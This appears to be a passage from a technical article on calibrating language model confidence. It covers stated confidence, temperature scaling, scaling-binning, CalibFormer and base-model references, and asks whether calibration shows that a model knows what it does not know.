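The results for ECE are more mixed, and on some datasets stated confidence had the lower error. This can happen just because a model states nearly the same confidence for every answer and that confidence is close to its accuracy. GPT-4's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.038 on OpenBookQA, where 94% of its answers were right, but 0.420 on abstract algebra, where 48% were. If all of the algebra error was overconfidence, GPT-4's stated confidence on that subject averaged 0.90.

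GPT-4 stated a confidence of exactly 0.9 for half of the questions, and it used only eight different values across the 12 datasets. Llama 2's token probabilities took 1,456 different values. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that round numbers such as 90% are more common in training text, and that the resulting ties explain why stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones so poorly. But ties at 0.9 can't be the whole explanation. If half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones had a confidence of 0.9, a quarter of the right-wrong pairs would be ties, and AUROC could still be as high as 0.875.

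Another of their experiments measures the effect of ties more directly. They adjusted each of GPT-4's stated confidences by adding a tiny fraction of Llama 2's confidence in its own answer to the same question. This reordered only answers with the same stated confidence. AUROC rose from 0.65 to 0.69, a clear improvement that still left most of the weakness in place. Llama 2's confidence helped predict GPT-4's mistakes, which also suggests that questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for another.

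Asking the model several times also improved discrimination but not calibration. A method by Xiong and colleagues (2023), which samples GPT-4 five times and combines the stated confidences, raised AUROC from 0.650 to 0.719 but also raised ECE from 0.164 to 0.187.

All of these models date from 2023 or earlier. Stated confidence was more reliable in the more accurate models, so the figures are a poor guide to how reliable it is in current ones.

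### What examples do to stated confidence

Examples in a prompt can show a model how to state its confidence as well as how to answer. Lin and colleagues tested this with the original GPT-3, without fine-tuning. They put 1 to 50 examples in the prompt, each with an arithmetic question, GPT-3's answer and the matching success rate. With few examples, GPT-3 was visibly miscalibrated. It began to improve at 25 examples, and at 50 it was almost as well calibrated as the fine-tuned model.

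GPT-3's answers were the same throughout this experiment, because the researchers had collected them beforehand without examples and the prompt only asked for a confidence in a given answer. The improvement must therefore have come from the confidence and not from higher accuracy. In most comparisons of prompts with different numbers of examples, both can change.

However, the researchers took two precautions, and results might be worse without them. They drew new random examples for every question, because with a fixed set GPT-3 tended to copy the confidence in the most recent example. This resembles the recency bias that Zhao and colleagues found in GPT-3's answers. The researchers also averaged GPT-3's five most likely numbers, weighted by their probabilities, instead of taking only the most likely one. If GPT-3 gave "40%" a probability of 0.5, "60%" 0.3 and "90%" 0.2, the average would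 be 0.5 × 40 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.2 × 90 = 56%, although GPT-3 would most often write "40%". The average is smoother than what a user would see and reduces the effect of copying a single number.

Shrivastava and colleagues found little copying of confidence values from the prompt. They avoided real examples because these might bias the stated confidence, but they included two placeholders to show the format. The first had the words "This is a question", options such as "first answer" and a confidence of 0.4. The second was similar, with a confidence of 0.7. When the researchers changed these numbers and answers, the stated confidences barely changed. GPT-4's most common stated confidence, 0.9, appeared in neither placeholder.

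The two findings are compatible. A base model such as GPT-3 continues the pattern in its prompt, and a real question with a real confidence gives it a pattern to copy. Most of the models in the later study had been trained to follow instructions, and the placeholders were obviously not real questions. Examples can shift a stated confidence towards the numbers they show, but the evidence for this comes from one older base model. A developer can check for this effect by changing the numbers in the examples and seeing whether the stated confidences change in the same direction.

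### Signs of doubt in the reasoning

Shrivastava and colleagues tried 24 prompts, including asking the model to reason about how sure it is before stating its confidence, and saw little difference between the prompts overall. Their first impression was that such reasoning made overconfidence worse, because the models often produced mistaken justifications for their answers. This is the same problem as with the answer token, since a number written after a one-sided argument will tend to fit the argument.

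The reasoning can still be useful to a reader. On CommonsenseQA, Zhang and colleagues checked explanations by hand and found that correct explanations usually accompanied correct answers, even though token probabilities were high for many wrong answers.

Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, used a language model to do this reading. They studied Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and had a separate predictor estimate whether each of its responses was correct. The annotating model then answered fixed questions about the reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty or revised an earlier claim. For responses about computer security with a predicted confidence of 70% to 80%, the predictor looked well calibrated until the researchers divided the responses by one of these properties:

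| Responses | Average confidence | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| All | 76.1% | 74.7% |
| Reasoning considers several plausible answers | 75.6% | 50.0% |
| Other reasoning | 76.4% | 90.6% |

The predictor was 26 points overconfident in one group and 14 points underconfident in the other, and the errors cancelled out in the total. The groups may be small, since the percentages fit counts as low as 17 right answers out of 34 and 48 out of 53. Even then, the difference in accuracy of about 41 points would be more than four times its standard error. But the researchers chose this case as an illustration, so differences elsewhere are probably smaller.

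Correcting the predictor for properties of the reasoning as well as for topic lowered the Brier score by 4.5% to 15.0% across four benchmarks, compared with correcting for topic alone. Calibration error within topics stayed about the same, so most of the gain came from better distinguishing reliable responses from unreliable ones. The method Fedorova and colleagues use requires only that certain features of the written reasoning, such as hesitation between two answers, correlate with mistakes. It doesn't assume that the reasoning shows how the model reached its answer.

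## Correcting confidence with labelled examples

An operator with labelled questions can put some of them in the prompt and use others to correct the model's confidence. The simplest corrections change the confidence scores but not the answers. They work well when the model's confidence is wrong in the same way everywhere, but examples in a prompt can change the error from one prompt to the next.

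### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides every score by the same number T before the softmax. If option j has the score zⱼ, its corrected probability is

qⱼ = e^(zⱼ/T) / Σₖ e^(zₖ/T)

In the question about the planets, the four options had scores of 2, 4, 1 and 1, and the model's confidence in Mercury was 0.81. With T = 2 the scores become 1, 2, 0.5 and 0.5, and the confidence falls to 0.55. A T below 1 would raise the confidence.

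Guo and colleagues fit T on labelled questions held out from training, choosing the value that gives the lowest average of −ln(q), where q is the corrected probability of the right answer. Suppose a model answers 100 two-option questions, each with a confidence of 0.90, and gets 75 right.

| T | Confidence | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.655 |
| 1.5 | 0.81 | 0.574 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.562 |
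| 3 | 0.68 | 0.576 |

The loss is lowest at T = 2, where confidence equals accuracy. The best T depends on which questions are in the sample. It would have been 1.6 with 80 right answers and 2.6 with 70.

Guo and colleagues found this method surprisingly effective for image recognition. It cut ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% for a 110-layer network that sorts pictures into 100 categories. Matrix scaling, a more flexible correction with thousands of fitted numbers, raised the same network's ECE to 25.5% because it fitted noise in a small labelled set. Both methods rely on the labelled questions coming from the same distribution as those the model will answer later.

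A single temperature can't remove a bias towards one answer. If the four kinds of film review are equally common, the best temperature for the invented model that multiplies the odds of "Positive" by four is about 1.8. At that temperature, the model still answers "Positive" for reviews with a 30% chance of being positive, though its confidence falls from 0.63 to 0.57. For reviews with a 10% chance, it answers "Negative" and is right 90% of the time, but its confidence falls from 0.69 to 0.61, so the correction makes it more underconfident.

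Platt scaling, an older method that fits two numbers, a and b, can handle this case. It multiplies the score by a and adds b. If the score is the logarithm of the odds of "Positive", setting a = 1 and b = −ln 4 removes the bias completely.

### Scaling-binning

Kumar and colleagues showed that the usual tests underestimate the calibration error of scaling methods. These methods produce a continuous range of confidences, which the tests group into bins, and opposite errors within a bin can cancel. For one image-recognition model corrected with Platt scaling, the measured calibration error was about 0.02 with 15 bins, but finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice as large.

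Histogram binning sorts labelled answers into bins by the model's confidence. It then gives each new answer a confidence equal to the fraction of labelled answers in its bin that were correct, so only a few confidence values are possible. Each bin needs many labelled answers, because a fraction calculated from a small group is unreliable.

Scaling-binning, which Kumar and colleagues proposed, combines the two approaches. It uses a separate part of the labelled data for each step:

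1. Fit a simple function, such as Platt scaling, that turns the model's confidence into a corrected one.
2. Choose bins so that each holds the same number of corrected confidences.
3. Replace every corrected confidence with the average of the corrected confidences in its bin.

Suppose a bin holds 20 answers with corrected confidences spread evenly between 0.70 and 0.78. The average of these confidences has a standard error of about 0.005. The share of right answers among the 20 has a standard error of about 0.10, because each answer counts as either 0 or 1. Scaling-binning therefore needs far fewer labels than histogram binning when there are many bins. But if the fitted function is wrong by 0.10 throughout a bin, the bin's average will also be wrong by 0.10.

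### Corrections for LLaMA 2 7B

Zhang and colleagues tested temperature scaling and scaling-binning on the base model LLaMA 2 7B. They fitted each correction on training questions in three ways. In one, the training questions had no examples before them, and the same correction then served prompts with any number of examples. In another, they fitted a separate correction for each number of examples. In the last, they fixed the examples and fitted a correction for that exact prompt. These are the ECEs for prompts with one example:

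| Correction | Fitted | SST-2 | CB | RTE | AGNews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.223 | 0.316 | 0.110 | 0.057 |
| Temperature scaling | Without examples | 0.216 | 0.252 | 0.112 | 0.087 |
| Temperature scaling | For each number of examples | 0.197 | 0.357 | 0.115 | 0.074 |
| Temperature scaling | For each fixed prompt | 0.176 | 0.217 | 0.082 | 0.074 |
| Scaling-binning | Without examples | 0.062 | 0.130 | 0.083 | 0.013 |
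| Scaling-binning | For each number of examples | 0.007 | 0.109 | 0.084 | 0.009 |
| Scaling-binning | For each fixed prompt | 0.004 | 0.088 | 0.086 | 0.019 |

Temperature scaling often failed. On SST-2 it removed at most a fifth of the calibration error, and on AGNews it made calibration worse. Scaling-binning did much better on these two tasks. On RTE with eight examples, however, it only reduced ECE from 0.120 to between 0.112 and 0.117, so Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that it brings calibration errors below 0.1 doesn't hold for every task.

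The binning step probably contributes little to the improvement. Averaging within a bin leaves the bin's average confidence unchanged, so it can't remove an error that a binned ECE already measures. The improvement must come mainly from the fitted function. A prompt with one film review can bias the model towards that review's label. A temperature can't correct this bias, even when fitted to that exact prompt, but a more suitable function can.

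The lowest figures are also too low to accept without question. Zero-shot accuracies on SST-2 elsewhere in the paper, such as 0.483 and 0.607, match whole numbers of right answers out of 300, which suggests a sample of 300 reviews. On a sample of that size, even a perfectly calibrated model would usually have a measured ECE of at least 0.01. If all 1,821 test reviews were used and confidences were spread evenly over ten bins, such a model's measured ECE would be about 0.02. An ECE of 0.007 could mean that the corrected confidences were nearly all the same, or that some questions were used for both fitting and testing. Scaling-binning clearly helped on SST-2, but it is uncertain how much.

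Corrected probabilities can also have a low ECE and still be useless. On CB without examples, temperature scaling cut ECE from 0.125 to 0.015. Accuracy was 0.339, so the model's average confidence after correction was at most 0.354, close to the 0.333 it would have if it gave CB's three answers equal probability. The correction had apparently made the probabilities so even that they carried almost no information.

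### Why a correction may not suit another prompt

Suppose the last example in a prompt is a positive review, which multiplies the model's odds of "Positive" by four. An operator calibrates the model by fitting a correction that divides those odds by four. She then switches to a prompt whose last example is a negative review, which also divides the odds by four. With the old correction still in place, the odds are 16 times too low. The model gives a review with a 70% chance of being positive a probability of only 0.13, so it answers "Negative" with a confidence of 0.87 but is right only 30% of the time on such reviews.

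The number of examples can change the size of the error as well as its direction. A model that is underconfident after one example may be well calibrated after eight, and a temperature that raises its confidence after one will make it overconfident after eight. On AGNews with three examples, ECE rose from 0.121 to 0.160 when Zhang and colleagues applied the temperature they had fitted without examples.

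Fitting a separate correction for each fixed prompt avoids this mismatch but requires running many labelled questions through each prompt. It also rules out choosing different examples for each question, a practice that often improves accuracy.

### CalibFormer

The examples in a prompt already have labels, so they can also show how far to trust the model on that prompt. CalibFormer, a correction method by Dhar and colleagues, uses them this way:

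1. The language model reads the examples in order. Before it reads each example's label, the researchers record the probabilities it gives to the possible labels.
2. They describe each prediction with five numbers. Two are the probabilities of the model's first and second choices. The others describe the previous prediction: whether it was right, what probability it gave the true label, and the squared difference between that probability and 1.
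3. A small network with 0.61 million parameters reads this sequence and outputs the chance that the model's answer to the final question is right.

A prompt with three film reviews might produce these numbers. The first position has no previous prediction, so its last three columns hold fixed starting values.

| Prediction for | First choice | Second choice | Previous one right? | Previous probability of true label | Squared difference |
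|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Example 2 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Example 3 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.81 |
| Test question | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.02 |

The model got two of the three examples wrong, one of them with a confidence of 0.90. A sensible correction would therefore put the chance that its final answer is right well below 0.95.

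Dhar and colleagues used a great deal of labelled data to train the network to weigh such records. The data came from predictions by three language models on ten classification tasks. They also altered some of the confidences and labels so that the training data covered well-calibrated models as well as very overconfident ones. Once trained, the network needs no labels beyond those in the prompt, and it can correct confidences for models and tasks that were not in its training data.

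The network's input doesn't include the questions themselves. When Dhar and colleagues added a numerical summary of each text, the average ECE on new tasks rose from 5.4% to 8.5%, because the network had learned patterns in its training tasks that didn't hold in the new ones. Most of the useful information was in the model's confidence and its record of right and wrong predictions, since ECE was 5.5% with only these two features.

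### How much better CalibFormer is than a temperature

Dhar and colleagues also fitted a temperature to each prompt's own examples. One version used the same predictions as CalibFormer. Another had the model predict each example after reading about half of the others. These are the average ECEs with randomly chosen examples, for four language models that CalibFormer had not trained on:

| Model | No correction | Temperature, examples in order | Temperature, half of the others | CalibFormer |
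|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini-instruct | 25.7% | 9.1% | 9.1% | 7.2% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 20.9% | 7.6% | 7.5% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.2% | 8.2% | 6.7% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.2% | 7.3% | 7.5% | 4.9% |

CalibFormer has the lowest average for every model, but a temperature gives much of the same improvement. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the better temperature method removes 5.5 of the 7.7 points that CalibFormer removes. For Phi-4-mini-instruct, a temperature removes 16.6 of the 18.5 points.

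This result need not contradict the failures on LLaMA 2 7B, because the two studies tested different kinds of error. The newer study's models had further training after base training, and most were very overconfident, which is the error that a temperature corrects best. LLaMA 2 7B also had an ECE of 0.057 on AGNews before any correction, lower than any average ECE that temperature scaling reached in the newer study.

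Temperature scaling looks weaker when measured by the Brier score over all options. For Gemini, the average score was 0.246 without correction, 0.254 with the better temperature method and 0.223 with CalibFormer. Temperature scaling therefore made the probabilities worse overall, even though it improved calibration. The likely reason is that the Gemini prompts had only five to eight examples. An accurate model will often predict all of them correctly, and then the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero. The fitted temperature is therefore the lowest value allowed, and the next answer gets a confidence of nearly 1. CalibFormer has learned from many other prompts not to assign near-certain confidence after six correct answers in a row.

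More examples helped every correction method, because they provide more evidence about the model's errors.

CalibFormer works only for classification, where the possible answers are known and each prediction is either right or wrong. It also needs probabilities, which Gemini's interface returned for at most 20 tokens and only for newly generated text, so each example required a separate call. Dhar and colleagues also estimated the probabilities from 20 sampled labels, and CalibFormer handled the noise in these estimates better than temperature scaling did.

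The method can slightly harm a model that is already well calibrated. With similar examples, it raised the ECE of Qwen3.5-9B from 4.3% to 6.3% on Amazon Counterfactual and from 4.4% to 5.6% on MedQA. The two-point rise is large for an average over ten runs that typically differed by about one point, although Dhar and colleagues describe such differences as generally within the standard error. Temperature scaling did more harm, raising the ECE to 7.3% on Amazon Counterfactual and to at least 6.3% on MedQA.

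### Training a model to judge answers

With more labelled data and access to a model's weights, a developer can train the model to judge whether an answer is right. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, did this with Llama 2 and Mistral models. They collected a model's answers to about 20,000 questions from 16 datasets and labelled each answer right or wrong. They then trained the model to predict these labels from the question and the answer.

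They compared three versions. The first left the language model unchanged and trained a small network on its internal features. The second also trained a small set of added weights inside the language model, a technique called LoRA. The third used LoRA but asked the model in words whether the answer was correct, and read the confidence from the probabilities of "yes" and "no". The small network alone beat simpler methods on multiple-choice MMLU questions. On open questions, where the model had to write its own answer, good results required the third version.

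About 1,000 graded answers were enough to beat the methods that needed no such training, and adding more helped less after about 5,000. The training also needed a penalty for moving too far from the original model's predictions. Removing the penalty raised average ECE from 10.8% to 29.9% but barely changed AUROC, which was 71.6% with the penalty and 70.2% without it. A model trained on correctness can thus rank answers fairly well and still give badly calibrated confidence scores.

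Unlike CalibFormer, this method uses the content of the question and the answer, so it can give different confidences to two answers with the same token probabilities. It also works for open questions. However, it needs graded answers and one to three days of training on four graphics processors, whereas CalibFormer trains in under half an hour on one newer processor.

Kapoor and colleagues found that the method transferred well to new subjects even though it reads the text, which had tied CalibFormer to its training subjects. Confidence was about as reliable in the social sciences as in other fields, although the training data had almost no social science questions. Models trained on open questions also did well on multiple-choice ones, but transfer in the other direction was harder.

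To see what the models had learned, the researchers replaced the answers in the training data with wrong options but kept the original labels. A model could then learn only which questions tend to produce mistakes. It did surprisingly well, about as well as the small network on unchanged features, but much worse than a model trained on the real answers. The models had therefore learned both to recognise difficult questions and to judge the answers themselves.

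### Correcting confidence without labels

An operator with no labels can use a base model as a reference, since base models are often better calibrated than the chat models built from them. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) showed that choosing the temperature that brings the chat model's probabilities closest to the base model's makes the chat model underconfident, because the two models sometimes choose different answers.

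Suppose the base model gives B a probability of 0.6 and A 0.2, while the chat model answers A with a probability of 0.9. The base model's 0.6 is for a different answer, and its 0.2 for A underestimates the chat model's chance of being right if further training has improved its answers. With four options, 0.2 is below the 0.25 of a uniform guess. Luo and colleagues prove that the best match in such a case is an infinite temperature, which makes all options equally likely. A few such questions can push the fitted temperature far too high.

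Their method, Disagreement-Aware Confidence Alignment (DACA), fits the temperature only on questions where both models choose the same answer. For Gemma 3 12B Instruct, it cut the average ECE over the MMLU subjects from 23.7% to 8.6%. Fitting the temperature with labels reduced it to 9.8%, perhaps because each subject had too few labelled questions for a reliable fit. The reference model can come from another company. With Google's Gemma 3 12B base model as the reference, DACA cut the ECE of OpenAI's GPT-4o on a set of medical questions from 21.2% to 7.0%.

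The questions on which two models agree are probably easier than the rest, so a temperature fitted to them may leave the chat model overconfident on the others. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) avoids a shared temperature. In the simplest version of the method, the confidence is the average probability that the base model gives to the tokens of the chat model's response. Across five datasets and three model families, BaseCal's ECE was on average 42.9% lower than that of the best earlier methods that use no labels.

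Contextual calibration also needs no extra labels, but it may not reduce overconfidence. Methods that take their confidence from a base model reproduce that model's errors. For example, Qwen2.5-7B was much better calibrated on MMLU than at identifying the intent behind a user's request, and an operator without labels could not tell which of these cases her own task resembled.

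## Whether calibration shows that a model knows what it does not know

A correction can make a model's confidence calibrated without adding anything to what the model knows. That is awkward for a stronger claim that people sometimes draw from calibration, that a calibrated model knows what it does not know. Kadavath and colleagues come close to it when they write that a model with calibrated answers to questions such as "do you know the answer to X?" "must know something about what it knows". For ordinary multiple-choice confidence, the argument would be:

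1. The model's confidence matches its accuracy.
2. Only a predictor with information about its own errors could achieve this match.
3. Therefore the model knows what it does not know.

The confidence of several base models comes very close to matching their accuracy on MMLU. The argument's weak point is its claim that only an informed predictor could achieve this.

### Three ways to assign confidence to the same answers

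Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with four options each. It knows 600 of the answers and guesses the other 400, of which it gets 100 right by luck, so its accuracy is 70%. It could assign confidence in these three ways:

| Confidence | Known answers | Guesses | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Informed | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.93 | 0.075 |
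| Overconfident | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.22 |

A model that gives every answer the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy, is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not distinguish answers it knows from answers it guesses. That confidence reflects only the model's overall error rate, which an operator could calculate from a set of labelled answers. Calibration alone therefore does not show that a model knows what it does not know. At a minimum, the model's confidence must also separate right answers from wrong ones.

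Real models don't give every answer the same confidence, and in tests by Shrivastava and colleagues, token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.74. But in some models, confidence varies without closely tracking accuracy. Cheng and colleagues found that Llama chat models were about equally accurate at every level of confidence, and that in certain cases answers with lower confidence were right more often.

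The overconfident version has by far the worst ECE of the three and a slightly worse Brier score than the constant version, yet it separates known answers from guesses exactly as well as the informed version. Its confidence values are just on the wrong scale, and changing 0.98 to 1.00 and 0.85 to 0.25 would make them match the informed version's. If knowing what one does not know means being able to tell known answers from guesses, the overconfident model meets that definition, unlike the perfectly calibrated constant model.

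### Calibration within subjects and on new ones

Confidence can match accuracy over all questions while being too low in one subject and too high in another, as would happen here if the 600 known answers were all in history and the 400 guesses all in law. The argument therefore also requires confidence to match accuracy within each subject. The general form of this requirement is multicalibration, which Fedorova and colleagues describe as calibration within every group in a chosen collection, where the groups may overlap.

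A model could meet this requirement for subjects by assigning every history question a confidence equal to its average accuracy in history, even if it couldn't tell an easy history question from a hard one. Smaller groups would reveal this failure. Fedorova and colleagues point out that if every question were its own group, only the best possible predictor would pass. Calibration comes closer to knowledge of one's own errors as the groups get smaller, but no particular group size marks the point at which the model "knows".

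Calibration on new subjects is stronger evidence that a model knows what it does not know. A predictor given labelled results in history and law may have learned little more than the success rate for each subject. If its confidence still matches its accuracy in medicine, where it was given no results, those success rates can't explain the match.

### When none of the options is right

A model can give calibrated probabilities to four options just by comparing them with each other. In the question about the planets, Mercury had a probability of 0.81 and Venus 0.11. If someone removed Mercury from the list, and the model rescaled the other three probabilities from a total of 0.19 to a total of 1, its probability for Venus would rise to 0.58, even though it had no new evidence for Venus.

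Kadavath and colleagues tested whether their models could judge each option on its own merits by replacing the last option of each question with "none of the above". On MMLU, accuracy fell sharply and calibration became much worse. Even the 52-billion-parameter model was strongly biased against the new option. Neither five nor 20 examples in the prompt solved the problem. If the examples came from the altered questions, and "none of the above" was correct in a quarter of those questions, it would have appeared as a correct answer at least once in about three in four prompts with five examples and in nearly all prompts with 20. Unfamiliarity with the option is therefore unlikely to fully explain the bias.

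Later models had the same difficulty. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested 28 models on MMLU questions without examples, letting them reason in writing before answering. Replacing the right answer with "none of the above" lowered accuracy from 90.8% to 65.7% for DeepSeek-V3 and from 90.1% to 60.3% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Replacing a wrong option instead left the results close to normal. Accuracy fell much less in mathematics than in subjects such as business ethics, probably because a model can calculate an answer and then check whether it is on the list.

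The probability that GPT-4o mini assigned to its chosen letter fell by only 0.03 on average, so it was little use as a warning sign. But this is a weak test of the model's uncertainty, because when a letter follows written reasoning, its probability mostly reflects how well it fits that reasoning.

Tam and colleagues conclude that models lack the ability to reject all the options systematically. Two results they report are evidence against so strong a conclusion. In a classroom study they cite, students' average score fell by about a third, from 0.614 to 0.418, when "none of the above" was right, which doesn't show that the students had no idea of what they didn't know. Preference training on such questions raised the accuracy of Llama 3 8B from 28.5% to 57.7% when "none of the above" was right, but lowered it from 64.1% to 54.7% when it was wrong, so part of the gain must have come from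 the model choosing that option more often. The experiments do establish that high confidence in one option over the others is different from confidence that the option is right.

### Asking a model whether its answer is true

A more direct method is to show the model one answer and ask whether it is right:

```
Question: Which planet is closest to the Sun?
Proposed Answer: Venus
Is the proposed answer:
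(A) True
(B) False
The proposed answer is:
```

Kadavath and colleagues define P(True) as the probability a model assigns to the letter for "True". They first measured it on answers from existing tests, using one right and one wrong answer for each question. The largest model was well calibrated except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. Since half of the answers were right, a model that always gave 50% would also have been calibrated. But accuracy on this task rose with model size, so the larger models were not just giving 50% every time.

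The models then judged their own answers to trivia questions, arithmetic problems, missing-word questions, school mathematics problems and programming tasks. This was harder than judging the options in a test. A model usually rates an answer it has just produced as plausible, whereas a wrong option in a test may be easy to dismiss. Answers written by smaller models were easier for models of every size to judge.

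Without examples from the task, P(True) was poorly calibrated and typically lay close to 50%. Kadavath and colleagues call this setting zero-shot, but the prompt contained six general examples that they had written by hand, so the comparison is between six general examples and 20 from the task. The 20 examples mainly improved calibration. They improved AUROC much less, because the largest model already separated its right answers from its wrong ones quite well. On arithmetic, for instance, it was overconfident, like the model in the invented example. It gave nearly all of its answers a P(True) above 50%, whether they were right or wrong, but it tended to give the right ones higher values.

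On tasks with short answers, the model's judgment improved further when it saw five of its own attempts at a question before being asked about one of them. If three of the five agree, the model can use that as evidence. The benefit was smaller for programming and school mathematics, where the answers are long.

A high P(True) is useful to an operator because answers scored above 50% were right much more often than answers in general. Whether P(True) measures self-knowledge is less clear. Kadavath and colleagues describe it as a judgment about the world, since it concerns whether a certain answer is correct. The model has no explicit way to tell whether it or somebody else wrote the answer.

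### Predicting success before answering

Kadavath and colleagues tested self-knowledge more directly by training models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly, without seeing any proposed answer. They call this prediction P(IK), for "I know". For each question they sampled 30 answers. If 20 were right, the training data contained the question 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know". They added a small output layer to make the prediction and trained it together with the whole model.

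The share of sampled answers that are correct does not always measure knowledge. If a model is asked for any composite number between 1 and 100 and picks a number in that range at random, it will be right about 75% of the time. On most questions in these tests, though, random guesses would almost never be correct.

These are the results for the largest model. GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, was in neither set of training data.

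| Task | AUROC, trained on trivia only | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trivia only | Brier score, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

After training on trivia, the model predicted its success on new trivia questions well and with very good calibration. On other tasks its calibration was often poor, mostly because its predictions were too low, and its ability to rank questions by its chance of success varied. On LAMBADA, where the model fills in the last word of a passage, its AUROC was 0.606 and it predicted a low chance of success on nearly every passage. Its Brier score of 0.431 was far worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always predicting 50%.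 On arithmetic it ranked questions very well, with an AUROC of 0.928. Its Brier score there fell from 0.194 to 0.042 once the training included arithmetic, so much of the earlier error was probably in the size of the predictions rather than their order.

P(IK), the model's estimate of its chance of answering correctly, also changed with material in the prompt. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, P(IK) was 18%. It rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame came before the question. On mathematics problems, correct hints raised P(IK) more than misleading ones did, and hints from other problems lowered it. The model had been trained only on questions without such material, so it can't have learned this from labelled cases. But an article containing the answer makes a question easier for any reader, so the result does not show that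 the model was assessing itself in particular.

### Self-knowledge or the difficulty of the question

P(IK) might measure only how hard a question is in general. Nearly every model is more likely to name the capital of France correctly than that of a medieval duchy, and a predictor that has learned which questions are generally harder will have a good AUROC for any of these models. Kadavath and colleagues raised this objection themselves and tested it with two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, which had the same design but different training text. Each learned to predict its own success on trivia. The informative questions are the 650 that only A answered correctly and the 826 that only B did.

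| Average P(IK) given by | When only A was right | When only B was right |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.463 | 0.408 |
| Model B | 0.409 | 0.477 |

General difficulty can't explain this pattern. If A's questions were easier, both models should give them the higher values, but each model gave higher values to its own questions. However, the differences are only 5 to 7 points, and each model's average was below 50% even on the questions it answered correctly.

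The pattern could also arise without introspection. Each model had been trained on its own record of right and wrong answers, so A may have learned from the labels that it does well on, say, geography. To check this, the researchers also trained each model on the other's record. After training on A's record, both models predicted A's success equally well (AUROC 0.863), but after training on B's record, B predicted its own success better than A did (0.872 compared with 0.846). If B was also a slightly better predictor in general, the average advantage of predicting oneself was about 0.013.

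Later studies with larger models found little or no advantage either. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict whether each of them would answer MMLU questions correctly. In their main example, Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. This comparison proves little, because Llama answers 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so a predictor that always predicted "right" would have done as well. A stronger result came from Qwen3-8B, which they trained on the records of eight models, using as much data as they used for eight separate predictors. It predicted its own results better (AUROC 0.867) than a copy trained only on its own record (0.835). When the predictors could also read the answers, Qwen2.5 72B judged the correctness of Llama's answers more accurately than Llama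 did, presumably because it could answer more of the questions correctly.

One reason self-prediction has so little advantage is that models tend to fail on the same questions. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict a model's success from its internal activations after it read a question. They compared these with classifiers that used another model's activations for the same question. The three main models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and any two of them were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. Across all questions, a model's own activations gave no consistent advantage.

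On questions where the models differed, a model's own activations did better than another model's for facts but not for mathematics. The advantage for facts appeared from about the tenth to fifteenth layer onwards, which fits the idea that the activations reflect whether the model has retrieved something from memory. The difficulty of a mathematics problem may depend more on the problem itself, so any model can detect it.

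This advantage is easy to overstate. On trivia questions that one model answered correctly and the other did not, the reported differences imply that classifiers using a model's own activations had an average AUROC of only about 0.50 to 0.57, barely better than chance. The comparison also puts classifiers using the other model's activations at a disadvantage, because those activations partly reflect the other model's chance of success, and on these questions its result is always the opposite of the one being predicted. This effect could occur only if activations carried some information specific to each model, so the evidence for such information is good, but the information seems to be of little practical use on its own.

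Frontier models don't seem to have more self-knowledge than other models. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) asked 12 models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, to predict their own behaviour in nine tests. In the test of capability in different subjects, the models' predictions had a correlation of 0.43 with their results when they could see the exact questions. The correlation was 0.40 when the same models made predictions about "capable AI agents in general", and 0.83 when the prediction was the average of the other models' actual results. Only about 4% of the reliable variation in this test was specific to a model, so self-knowledge could add almost nothing. The larger models were better at predicting the behaviour of AI systems, but not their own behaviour in particular.

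Whether these results refute the claim depends on what "knows" means. A student who skips a question because everyone finds that topic hard has correctly inferred her own ignorance without searching her memory. In this sense, a model that judges difficulty accurately does know something about its limits. If "knows" means that the model has access to its own state that an outside observer lacks, calibration provides very little evidence either way. A model could even recognise what it knows through a dedicated mechanism that doesn't examine its memory. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which the mechanism for recognising whether the model knows an entity appeared to operate separately from the ones that retrieve facts about that entity.

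### What examples add to a model's knowledge of its limits

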